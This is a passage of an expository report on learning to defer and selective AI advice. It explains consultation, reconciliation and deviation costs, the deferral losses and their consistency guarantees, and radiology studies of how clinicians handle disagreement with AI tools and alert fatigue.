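# Learning to defer and selective advice: the human cost of contradicting a prediction

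## What are deferral and advice, and where does disagreement cost effort?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies how to divide decisions between an algorithm and a person. The algorithm decides some cases alone and passes the others to the person. In a related line of research, the person decides every case and the algorithm offers recommendations on all or some of them. The usual examples are reading medical images, moderating online content and deciding bail. In these settings, the algorithm may be accurate overall while the person has information it lacks and often has to answer for the result.

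Deferral and advice both demand considerable human effort, though for different reasons. Reading a case takes time, and reaching a view on it and then finding that the software disagrees takes more. A person who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong may also face an audit or a lawsuit. Few models account for all of these burdens, so it helps to know which arrangement a model describes before relying on it to decide when to involve a person.

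*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer as an extension of rejection learning, an older approach in which a model can decline to answer but incurs a fixed penalty each time. That penalty is the same no matter who takes the case. The paper gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on lesions without pigment. Under rejection learning, the model would pass those lesions to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should answer. Learning to defer therefore replaces the fixed penalty with the loss that the person would incur on that case, and a system can learn when to defer from records of past decisions.

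### One scan, four arrangements

Suppose a hospital wants to know which chest X-rays show pneumonia. It has a radiologist and a classifier, a program trained on past scans to answer yes or no. The case, x, is the scan and any other data the classifier receives. The truth, y, is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. The radiologist's initial judgement, h, is the answer she would give before seeing any prediction. The classifier, f, makes the prediction ŷ = f(x).

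The hospital could let the classifier alone decide every scan, so that each gets the answer ŷ, or let the radiologist alone decide, so that each gets the answer h.

Under deferral, a rule decides which scans go to the radiologist, who reads them without any input from the classifier. For the rest, ŷ is the final decision and no person looks at the scan. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the triage of chest X-rays this way, as a step short of full automation. It also cites content moderation at Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters the easily detected material and human moderators screen the rest.

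Under advice, the radiologist reads every scan and makes the final decision. She forms her judgement h, the system shows her the classifier's prediction ŷ, and she either keeps her answer or adopts ŷ. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, give the commercial example of ClearRead Xray, which offers diagnostic advice after the physician has made a first interpretation. Selective advice adds a rule that withholds the prediction on some scans, and on those scans h becomes the final decision.

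Deferral and advice differ in who chooses between the software's answer and the radiologist's. With deferral, the software chooses before the radiologist has read anything, while with advice the radiologist chooses after reading the scan. Part of the case for advice is legal and ethical. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) notes that society can hold a human expert accountable for a decision, but not an algorithm.

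Papers do not always follow this division in their labels. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied clinicians who treated patients with acute respiratory failure while a model scored three possible causes. For some causes, the model hid its score and displayed a message that it "defers to you". The paper also calls this design "AI deferral", but the clinicians decided every case, so this report calls it selective advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "AI abstention", which also covers advice that a system sometimes withholds.

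Some designs combine deferral with advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a policy that automates the cases on which the AI is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's prediction. Below, "plain deferral" means deferral in which the person sees no prediction.

### Why advice has to contradict

Once a radiologist has formed her own judgement h, the classifier's prediction ŷ can change her decision only if ŷ ≠ h. If she and the classifier both read the scan as clear, her final answer is "clear" whether she trusts the software or ignores it, though the agreement may reassure her. Wolczynski and colleagues' 2024 framework starts from the observation that advice can improve an independent judgement only by contradicting it.

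A contradiction can also do harm. On a yes-or-no question, adopting ŷ when it contradicts the radiologist corrects her if she was wrong and introduces an error if she was right. With three or more possible diagnoses, both may be wrong, and switching may gain nothing. The benefit of advice therefore depends on how often the classifier is right when the two disagree, which its overall accuracy does not measure. For example, a classifier that is right on 95% of scans is of little use to a radiologist who gets the same 95% right.

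It also depends on whether she accepts the advice. The acceptance probability p is the chance that she adopts a recommendation that contradicts her own answer on this case. It is undefined when the two agree. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, call the way a person accepts or rejects advice "algorithm discretion behavior". They model it as imperfect and different for each person, so a radiologist may reject good advice and accept bad. In their later framework, p depends on her confidence in her own answer and on the confidence the model reports. It describes what she will do, which may differ from what she should do. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time.

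Plain deferral produces no contradictions. The classifier may well have computed an answer for a scan it passes to the radiologist, and that answer may differ from the radiologist's, but nobody compares the two. On the scans the classifier keeps, the radiologist gives no answer h to contradict. This is why Wolczynski and colleagues could say in 2022 that deferral methods do not need to model a person's discretion or the cost of contradictory advice.

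The argument assumes that the radiologist forms a view before she sees the prediction. If the software shows ŷ first, h is the answer she would have given without it, and no record of that answer exists. The definition of a contradiction still holds, but nobody can observe one directly.

### Three costs on one scan

The consultation fee β is the fixed cost of using a person on a case. The hospital pays it for the radiologist's time, whether or not anyone disagrees with her. The fee can be large enough to determine whether a practice is adopted. Having a second radiologist read every image improves accuracy, but Wolczynski and colleagues recount that doubts about cost-effectiveness have kept double reading from becoming common in the United States. Models of deferral often include such a fee. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), for instance, a system can consult several experts, and the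 total loss adds the fee for each expert consulted to the loss from any error in the answer used.

The reconciliation cost α is the effort of weighing one contradictory prediction. The radiologist goes back to the scan, looks for what she might have missed and decides which reading to believe. She makes that effort whether or not she ends up accepting the prediction. α is measured in wrong decisions, so α = 0.1 means that ten contradictions count as much as one misdiagnosis. Its value depends on the setting, and an overstretched emergency department would presumably set it higher than a clinic that specialises in second opinions. Using one α for every contradiction is a simplification, since a faint shadow near the heart will take longer to settle than an obvious slip. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments found the burden so heavy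 that they stopped using the AI's input.

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) define the deviation cost Δ as the extra penalty a person expects for a mistake made against the algorithm's recommendation. The radiologist faces this penalty only if she overrules the classifier and is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess trace it partly to institutions such as malpractice law, under which a doctor may have to show that her conduct did not depart from accepted practice. They also offer a psychological source, loss aversion, which is the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Here the person measures the loss relative to the recommended action.

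Suppose a patient has pneumonia (y = 1), but the radiologist judges the scan clear (h = 0) and the classifier flags it (ŷ = 1). A wrong decision has a loss of 1, and we use made-up values of β = 0.05, α = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5.

| What happens to the scan | Final decision | Loss from error | β | α | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides alone | pneumonia (right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person decides alone | clear (wrong) | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
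| Deferral, classifier keeps the scan | pneumonia (right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deferral, radiologist receives the scan | clear (wrong) | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice, radiologist adopts it | pneumonia (right) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Advice, radiologist overrules it | clear (wrong) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Selective advice, system stays silent | clear (wrong) | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If the true label is instead y = 0, a radiologist who overrules the classifier is right, so she incurs β and α but not Δ. If she adopts its answer, she is wrong but still does not incur Δ, because she followed the recommendation. When h and ŷ agree on a scan, the only cost besides that of any error is β.

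Not all the columns should be added together. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish the losses of the organisation that designs the algorithm from the losses the decision-maker feels, and they count Δ only among the latter. A missed pneumonia harms the patient equally whatever the software recommended, so Δ matters to the hospital only because it changes what the radiologist decides. The total team loss therefore leaves out Δ and adds the loss from wrong final decisions to the reconciliation costs. It also leaves out β, because under advice the radiologist reads every scan and the fee is the same whether or not the system makes a recommendation. Whether a contradiction is worth its effort then depends on α, p and the chance that each party is right. In plain deferral, β varies with the number of scans passed on, and α does not arise.

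Two variants show why the costs need separate names. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case independently and that a second person settle any disagreement without AI advice. Each disagreement adds a second consultation fee, but nobody has to reconcile a prediction with a view they have already formed. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let a system choose both an expert and a piece of information to buy for that expert, such as a retrieved document. They call the information "advice" and give it a separate fee, γ. In the hospital, this would resemble ordering a blood test before the radiologist reads the scan. A blood test supplies evidence but no rival diagnosis, so their model has no equivalent of α.

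### Two senses of "the cost of contradicting"

The "human cost of contradicting a prediction" can mean the cost to a person when the algorithm contradicts her, or the cost to her of contradicting the algorithm. The reconciliation cost α is the first kind, and the deviation cost Δ is the second. The table shows that both can arise on the same scan, and they can affect behaviour in opposite directions.

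The effort α of weighing a contradictory prediction can affect whether a radiologist looks at the predictions at all. If contradictions arrive all day and each one takes several minutes, she has a reason to stop looking, and then she keeps h every time. Once she has weighed a contradiction, she has already made the effort, so α gives her no reason to favour either answer. The penalty Δ does affect that choice, and it favours ŷ. If she fears having to explain a missed pneumonia that the software had flagged, she may call the scan positive even when her own reading says otherwise. McLaughlin and Spiess allow the penalty for a risky decision against cautious advice to differ from the penalty for a cautious decision against risky advice. They expect the first to be larger in many settings, since doctors are seldom taken to court for ordering an unnecessary test.

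The two effects are hard to tell apart in records of final decisions. A moderate acceptance rate might come from a radiologist who weighs each prediction on its merits, or equally from one who ignores most predictions and gives in on the few where overruling looks dangerous. An estimate of p from past behaviour reflects the Δ in force at the time, so it would shift if the hospital changed its audit policy.

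### Notation, and what other papers mean by it

From here on, x is the case, y the truth, h the person's initial judgement, f the classifier, ŷ its prediction and p the acceptance probability, with β, α and Δ as defined above. This notation mostly follows Wolczynski and colleagues' 2024 paper. Much of the deferral literature uses the same letters for other things, and h is the easiest to misread because several papers use it for the machine.

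Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, write the cost of deferring as α times the expert's error, plus β. Their β is a consultation fee, as it is here. Their α sets how heavily the expert's mistakes count and is unrelated to disagreement.

| Work | Person's judgement | Algorithm | Fee for using a person | Meaning of α |
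|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation here | h | f, with prediction ŷ | β | effort of weighing one contradiction |
| Wolczynski and colleagues, 2024 | h | m, with prediction ŷ | none | effort of weighing one contradiction |
| Madras and colleagues | h | f | γ with the subscript "defer" | a constant loss for the human |
| Mozannar and Sontag | m | h | c(x) | training weight on cases the expert gets right |
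| Mao and colleagues | g | h | β | weight on the expert's errors |

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* also uses h(x) for the system's own prediction. Its β is the consultation fee, as it is in Montreuil and colleagues. In McLaughlin and Spiess, capital H is the private information a person has about a case, and h is the judgement that would follow from it. Their p is the threshold probability of a bad outcome above which the decision-maker chooses the safe option.

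## How does a system learn when to hand a case to a person?

### Declining to answer at a fixed price

Rejection learning, also called the reject option, goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. A classifier's expected loss is the chance that it is wrong if it answers, and a fixed amount c if it declines. As Mozannar and Sontag summarise the result, it should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. With c = 0.1, a chest X-ray classifier would answer when it gave one diagnosis a probability of at least 90%. A related method, selective classification, limits the share of cases that the classifier may decline instead of assigning a loss to declining.

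Neither method accounts for who takes a declined case, so learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty for declining with the person's own loss on that case. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection learning is the special case in which this loss is constant. If a radiologist had the same expected loss on every scan, a fixed penalty would work equally well.

One way to train a system that defers is to take an existing yes-or-no classifier and set two thresholds on its score. The system answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and passes everything in between to a person. Another way is to train a separate output for the probability of deferral, which can depend on the case as well as on the score. This helps because a radiologist may read one scan better than another even when the classifier gives both the same score.

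Madras and colleagues also added a penalty for unequal error rates between social groups, so a system could learn to keep cases where the person was biased. They tested all this on simulated decision-makers because records of real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

### The deferral loss and its best rule

Let r(x) = 1 if the system defers case x and r(x) = 0 if it keeps it. The deferral loss is:

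L(f, r) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + (1{h ≠ y} + β) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{·} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. The system loses one unit if it keeps a case and the classifier is wrong. If it defers the case, it loses the consultation fee β, plus one unit if the person is wrong.

Each case adds to this average separately, so the best rule can treat them one at a time. If the system keeps x, the best it can do is to choose the most probable label, and its expected loss is 1 − max P(y = k | x), where the maximum runs over the labels k. If it defers, its expected loss is 1 − P(h = y | x) + β. It should therefore defer when:

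P(h = y | x) − β > max P(y = k | x)

Suppose that on scans like this one the radiologist is right 85% of the time, the classifier is right 80% of the time, and the fee for deferring is 0.08. Deferring has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23, against 0.20 for keeping the scan, so the system keeps it even though the radiologist is more accurate. It would defer only if the fee were below 0.05.

The rule compares accuracy on cases that look like x, so a radiologist who is worse than the classifier on average should still get the scans on which she is sufficiently better. She may also have information that the system lacks, such as what the patient told her this morning. If two scans are identical, the system cannot use that information to distinguish them, so it can only learn how often she is right on scans of that kind.

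To learn when to defer, a system needs past cases that record the features x, the person's judgement h and the truth y. The truth should not simply be the same person's opinion. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) give the example of y as a label agreed by three or more radiologists and h as the judgement of another radiologist outside that group. Collecting such data takes a lot of expert work. To reduce it, Mozannar and Sontag tried using data in which the expert had judged only some of the cases. They trained a model on those cases to predict when the expert would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the rest.

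One approach is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and compare the two probabilities. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this recovers the best rule, but the classifier is trained without any information about the person it will work with. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the problem with two groups of cases, a classifier that can only draw a straight line, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. A line fitted to all the cases classifies neither group well. A line fitted only to the smaller group would classify that group well and leave the rest to the expert. To find that line, the system has to learn the classifier and the deferral rule together.

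### Why training cannot minimise this loss directly

The deferral loss counts mistakes. A slight change to a network's parameters usually leaves every decision, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but when a decision flips, the loss jumps. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, cannot minimize this loss directly because it follows the slope, which is zero almost everywhere.

The jumps are only part of the difficulty. Mozannar and colleagues studied yes-or-no problems in which both the classifier and the deferral rule are linear, and assumed that some such pair makes no mistakes. Linear programming can quickly find a perfect linear classifier when there is no deferral. But they proved that, with deferral, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair even slightly better than a coin flip, unless two classes of computational problem called NP and RP are equal, which most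 theorists doubt.

The proof uses the case of a person who always answers "no". The combined system then answers "yes" only when the classifier predicts "yes" and the rule doesn't hand the case to the person. Each condition holds on one side of a boundary, so the system has to learn the region where the two sides overlap, a problem already known to be hard.

For datasets of moderate size, commercial software can solve the exact problem, written as a mixed-integer linear program. For larger datasets, researchers usually use a surrogate loss, a smooth function that training minimises in place of the error count.

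### A surrogate with a "defer" output

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more label. A network for K diagnoses gets K + 1 outputs, the last of which means "defer". It computes a score for each output, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. We write s(k) for the share of label k and s(defer) for the share of deferral. The output with the largest share is the decision. The loss on one training case is:

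−log s(y) − 1{h = y} · log s(defer)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classification, and it falls as the share of the true label rises. The second term is present only if the person was right, and it falls as the share of "defer" rises. When the person was wrong, training therefore pushes the network only towards answering correctly itself. When the person was right, the two terms compete, because one share can grow only if others shrink.

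Over many cases that look like x, the competition settles at these values:

s(k) = P(y = k | x) / (1 + P(h = y | x))

s(defer) = P(h = y | x) / (1 + P(h = y | x))

The denominators are the same, so the option with the largest probability gets the largest share, and the network follows the best rule for β = 0. In the example above, with two possible diagnoses, the shares are 0.43 for the likelier diagnosis, 0.11 for the other and 0.46 for "defer", so without a fee the network correctly defers.

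Mozannar and Sontag also give a version for general penalties, which weights each output by how far its penalty falls below the largest penalty on that case. With β = 0.08, the shares become about 0.45, 0.12 and 0.43, and the network classifies the scan itself instead of deferring.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, show where this kind of loss comes from. Let c be the total cost of deferring a case. A system that defers has not named the true label, so the deferral loss on that case equals:

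1{output ≠ y} + (1 − c) · 1{output ≠ defer} − (1 − c)

The last part does not depend on what the system does. Replacing each of the two remaining counts with a smooth loss gives a usable surrogate. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate is one example. The same derivation works for several experts with different fees.

A surrogate is useful only if minimising it leads to good decisions. Mozannar and Sontag proved that theirs is Bayes-consistent, which means that if training could choose any function and minimise the surrogate over the whole population of cases, the resulting decisions would also minimise the deferral loss.

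No real system gets that far, so later work examined the effect of falling short. In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved for one surrogate that if its average value is within ε of its minimum, the deferral loss is within √(2ε) of its own minimum, again assuming an unrestricted choice of functions. To guarantee a deferral loss within 0.02 of its minimum under this bound, training would have to bring the surrogate within 0.0002 of its minimum.

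### Estimating how often the person is right

A hospital may also want to know how likely the radiologist is to be right, either to report the risk or to adjust the deferral rule when her fee changes. At the optimum, this probability, P(h = y | x), equals s(defer) / (1 − s(defer)), where s(defer) is the softmax share for deferring. But Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, pointed out that the ratio exceeds 1 whenever s(defer) is above one half, and nothing in the training prevents that. In a simulation with images and an artificial expert, the estimate was above 1 on 39.4% of test cases.

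Verma and Nalisnick proposed replacing the shared softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers. Each of the first K estimates the probability that a particular label, such as pneumonia or healthy lung, is correct, and the last estimates the probability that the expert will be right. Because the "defer" score is computed separately from the label scores, it is a proper probability between 0 and 1. The system still picks the highest score, and Verma and Nalisnick proved that the loss used to train these classifiers is also Bayes-consistent. In the same simulation, the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy was 7.6 percentage points with the softmax and 3.0 with the separate classifiers, even though the softmax estimates had been capped at 1.

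Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) traced the invalid probability estimates to the symmetry of the earlier losses, which treat "defer" like any other label, rather than to softmax itself. Their paper, *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, introduces an asymmetric softmax loss that gives valid probabilities and keeps Bayes-consistency.

### Perfect pairs that training missed

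The guarantee of Bayes-consistency assumes that the model can be any function. A hospital with a few thousand labelled scans may prefer a simple linear model, and then the guarantee no longer applies. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues generated data on which some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together made no mistakes, but training with the earlier surrogate losses failed to find a pair with an error near zero.

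The softmax loss above shows how this can happen. Suppose the person gets a case right and the network defers it, with a share of 0.98 for "defer" and 0.01 for the true label. The decision is correct, yet the loss is 4.63, almost all of it from the term for the true label. The loss would be lowest, at 1.39, if the network split its shares evenly between "defer" and the true label. Training therefore uses some of a simple model's limited capacity on cases that the person will handle anyway.

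Mozannar and colleagues proposed a different loss:

−2 log( s(y) + 1{h = y} · s(defer) )

When the person is right, the loss depends only on the sum of the two shares, so the network can either name the label or defer. The confident deferral now has a loss of 0.02. This surrogate has realizable consistency, meaning that if the chosen family of models contains a pair with zero error, minimising the surrogate finds such a pair. This guarantee requires a family whose scores can be multiplied by any constant, as those of linear models and many neural networks can.

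The new loss is not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution. It still reached zero training error in the linear tests, and a convex loss with the same guarantee would contradict the hardness result. The classifier may also be bad at the cases it defers, because nothing makes it learn them. This would be a problem when no radiologist is available. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding an ordinary classification term to correct this, but doing so gives up the guarantee.

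They also could not establish whether their loss was Bayes-consistent. Realizable consistency does not imply Bayes consistency, because it covers only problems that some available pair can solve perfectly. An extension of the loss in Madras and colleagues' paper is realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag tried it on images in 2020, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's training loss kept falling towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, so deferral never looked worthwhile.

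### Losses with both guarantees

Mao, Mohri and Zhong settled the open question in 2024 with a family of losses of the form:

c · Ψ( s(y) ) + (1 − c) · Ψ( s(y) + s(defer) )

Ψ is a decreasing function. If Ψ(t) = −log t and c only records whether the person is wrong, this is the 2023 loss up to a constant factor. It is then provably both Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent. The proof does not extend to other costs, such as a consultation fee.

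For general costs they recommend Ψ(t) = 1 − t, which simplifies the loss to 1 − s(y) − (1 − c) · s(defer). On average over cases that look like x, the loss is lowest when the network puts its whole share on the option with the largest value. A label's value is its probability, and the value of deferring is 1 minus its expected cost. With a fee β, the value of deferring is P(h = y | x) − β, so the network reproduces the best rule. In the running example, the top label has a value of 0.80 and deferring has a value of 0.77, so the network keeps the scan.

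| Surrogate | Bayes-consistent | Realizable-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss extended from Madras and colleagues | no | yes |
| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | yes | no |
| Verma and Nalisnick, 2022 | yes | no |
| Mao and colleagues, 2023 | yes | no |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023 | yes, without a fee (proved in 2024) | yes |
| Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024, with Ψ(t) = 1 − t | yes, for general costs | yes |

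Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended these results to several experts. They also studied two-stage deferral, in which the predictor is already trained and the system learns only where to send each case. This suits large language models, which are expensive to retrain. With one predictor and one person, the two-stage loss has both guarantees under mild conditions. With more experts, their proof of realizable consistency assumes that at most one of them is right on any given case. The predictor counts as an expert, so an easy scan that the software and two radiologists all read correctly breaks the assumption. Mao, Mohri and Zhong list overlapping expertise as a subject for future work.

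In their experiments, the new losses came close to 100% accuracy on synthetic data that a linear model could solve perfectly, while the older ones fell short. On standard image datasets, the new and old losses were about equally accurate but sent different numbers of cases to the experts. On a set of photographed house numbers, three losses produced systems that were between 95.8% and 96.1% accurate but passed on 21%, 35% and 73% of the images, with the new loss passing on the most. These experts were simulated and had no fee. With human experts, the new loss would have created more than three times as much work as the loss that passed on the fewest images, for a gain of 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. Comparisons that report only accuracy can hide a large difference in human effort, and both guarantees concern a loss that does not include this effort unless someone sets β above zero.

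### Buying information for the expert

These methods all take the information available to each expert as given, but Montreuil and colleagues let the system buy more. The system must choose both an expert and a source of additional information, which may be "none", before it sees what the source contains. The total cost is the loss from any error plus the fees β and γ.

The best policy finds the source that gives each expert the lowest expected loss plus fee, where using no source has no fee. It then picks the expert with the lowest total. A source is worth buying for an expert if it reduces that expert's expected loss by more than its fee.

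Giving the expert more information can reverse a deferral decision. Suppose the patient's earlier scans would raise the radiologist's accuracy from 85% to 93%, and retrieving them adds 0.03 to her expected total. That total is now 0.07 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.18, which is lower than the classifier's 0.20. The system, which had kept the scan, should now retrieve the earlier ones and send them all to her.

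The same information can help one expert more than another. Montreuil and colleagues describe a bank that screens card payments with two models, one specialising in transactions and the other in account security. The customer's recent purchases may help the transaction model recognise a normal payment, while a report on the device may help the security model detect a stolen account. With two models and three options for information, the bank compares the expected costs of six combinations.

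Montreuil and colleagues proved that a router can learn to make the wrong choice when it is trained by multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information source, which is a natural way to combine the two. In their example, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert with no extra information. But with exponential losses, the router ranks experts by 2√(uv), where u and v are an expert's two penalties, and picks the lowest score. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the router picks the second because the first expert's score includes the 0.90 penalty for an option nobody would use.

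A system can avoid this error by treating every pair of expert and source as a separate output, in the manner of Mozannar and Sontag. This method is Bayes-consistent, but it uses the data poorly when the training records contain only some of the sources. Montreuil and colleagues instead use one expert without extra information as a reference, since that expert's result is known for every record. Their model learns how often the reference is wrong, and how often each other option is wrong when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, and an option is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the option's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The system adds each option's fee to its error rate and picks the option with the lowest total.

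They tested the method on fact-checking, with three language models as experts and retrieved passages as the information, and on fraud detection, with three statistical models. When training had access to every source, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried, but the margins were small. At one setting for fact-checking, its loss was 0.576 against 0.584 for the separate-outputs method, and at one setting for fraud detection it was 0.253 against 0.258.

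No people took part, and the method would be harder to use with them. A model can answer the same question with and without a document, and the first answer does not affect the second. A radiologist who has already read a scan cannot read it afresh with the patient's history, so a hospital would probably have to give the two versions to different radiologists or wait long enough for the radiologist to forget the first reading.

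### What the deferral loss leaves out

The deferral loss uses the person's judgement h as the final decision on every case she receives. This is correct in plain deferral, but not if the hospital also shows her the classifier's answer on the scans it passes to her. The result then also depends on her acceptance probability p, which the loss omits. A system trained on her unaided readings would misestimate her accuracy when she sees the prediction.

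The reconciliation cost α is also missing. The fees β and γ cannot replace it, because the system knows them before it acts. Whether α arises depends on h, which the system does not know when it decides whether to show ŷ. To account for α, the system would need to predict disagreement as well as errors.

The basic form also does not limit the person's workload. Under the best rule, whether a case is deferred depends only on that case, so if 60% of the day's scans meet the condition for deferral, the radiologist gets all of them. The loss assumes that she reads the last scan as accurately as the first. Raising β reduces the number of deferred scans but does not set it in advance. Mozannar and colleagues add a cap on the share of cases that the system may defer, which limits the average workload but does not deal with queues or fatigue.

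## What does disagreeing with a prediction cost people in practice?

The chest X-ray example used made-up values of α = 0.1 for weighing a contradiction and Δ = 0.5 for a mistake made against the software. Real values are hard to find. Researchers have timed radiologists and programmers, and have asked mock jurors to judge doctors who overruled an AI, but none of this work gives α directly. α is an exchange rate between effort and errors, so even after the effort is measured in minutes, someone has to decide how many minutes are as bad as one wrong diagnosis.

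### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is the closest study of how people deal with contradictions. Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours in a large American teaching hospital, observing 40 radiologists and taking notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used different AI tools, for lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age (a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured). The radiologists formed a judgement before opening the AI's result, so the researchers could watch contradictions as they happened. In all three departments, the radiologist and the tool disagreed in most of the observed cases, and the tools never included an explanation for their results.

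The chest radiologists investigated when the tool circled a spot they hadn't marked. They zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. One of them found three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. α represents this effort, which the radiologists thought was worthwhile. They also felt more certain afterwards, even when they had overruled the tool, but α doesn't include that benefit.

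The breast radiologists each read scans for more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each case. They glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed most of them as false alarms. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. The bone-age radiologists had looked forward to their tool, but its answer roughly matched theirs in only about a third of cases, and they couldn't work out which parts of the hand it was using. Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists in these two departments either ignored the AI's input or accepted it without much reflection.

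Radiologists in the two departments still opened their tools' results but stopped weighing them, so it would be too strong to conclude that the burden drove the departments to stop using the tools.

The difference matters for measuring α. If a radiologist dismisses each contradiction in two seconds because working through it would take too much effort, timing her would give a low α. Lebovitz and colleagues did not time the disagreements, and their comparison can't isolate the effect of time pressure, since a CT scan offers many more views to re-examine than a single X-ray of a hand. The hospital also had little information on breast patients' long-term outcomes, so nobody could tell whether ignoring the breast tool had led to worse care.

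### About a minute per disagreement

Timings exist for another kind of scan. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program*, studied radiologists who read head CT scans remotely with a tool that flags suspected bleeding in the brain. These are the average reading times between January 2023 and February 2024, when the tool was in use:

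| Radiologist's report | AI result | Scans | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed | No flag | 52,281 | 8 min 38 s |
| No bleed | Flag | 4,464 | 9 min 40 s |
| Bleed | Flag | 1,192 | 13 min 34 s |
| Bleed | No flag | 384 | 14 min 23 s |

Radiologists took 62 seconds longer to read a scan when the tool flagged a bleed that they did not find, and 49 seconds longer when they found one that the tool had missed. The first kind of disagreement was much more common. The tool was right on 91.7% of all scans, but only 2.7% of scans showed a bleed, so about four flags in five were false. At 62 seconds each, the radiologists spent nearly four extra minutes on false alarms for every bleed that the tool flagged correctly. Del Gaizo and colleagues concluded that in a busy practice where bleeds are rare, the lost time may outweigh the benefits.

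Because this is an observational study, the extra minute may not all be due to the disagreement. Calcium deposits or a patient's movement can trigger a false flag and also make a scan slower to read. The table also sorts scans by the radiologist's final report, which may differ from her initial judgement h. If she first saw nothing and then accepted the tool's flag, the scan counts as an agreement, even though she had to reconcile a contradiction.

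If each disagreement does take 62 seconds, then α = 0.1 makes a missed brain bleed only about as bad as ten minutes of reading time, which few hospitals would accept. If α covers only the radiologist's time, it should be far below 0.1 for brain bleeds. A higher value would need another justification, such as the delay for the next patient or the strain of doubting one's own reading all day.

### Alert fatigue

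People tend to respond less to warnings as they receive more of them. Clinicians call this alert fatigue, and it was a problem in medical software well before current AI tools. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues of repeated alerts in a clinical system as evidence that a heavy alert load can make clinicians less responsive.

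Their own June 2026 study followed up the work on reading times with an anonymous survey of 65 radiologists who had access to such a tool. Only 12 thought that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 20 said that frequent ones made them second-guess their decisions. Twenty-two agreed that the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, while the other 43 were neutral or disagreed. Just seven said that the tool had shortened their reading time.

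Thirty-three of the radiologists surveyed said they trusted the tool when it agreed with their own interpretation, and two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Most of this trust therefore applied to cases where the tool gave them no reason to change their interpretation. But these answers are self-reported, and a radiologist who distrusts a conflicting flag may still look again and find the bleed. Radiologists with complaints may also have been more likely to respond to the survey.

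A constant α doesn't fully capture alert fatigue, because it gives the fiftieth false alarm of the week the same cost as the first. With alert fatigue, a false alarm today also makes the radiologist less likely to weigh a correct alarm tomorrow, which lowers the acceptance probability p on a later scan where the tool is right. Neither the reading times nor the survey measures this delayed effect.

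### Programmers who accept first and check later

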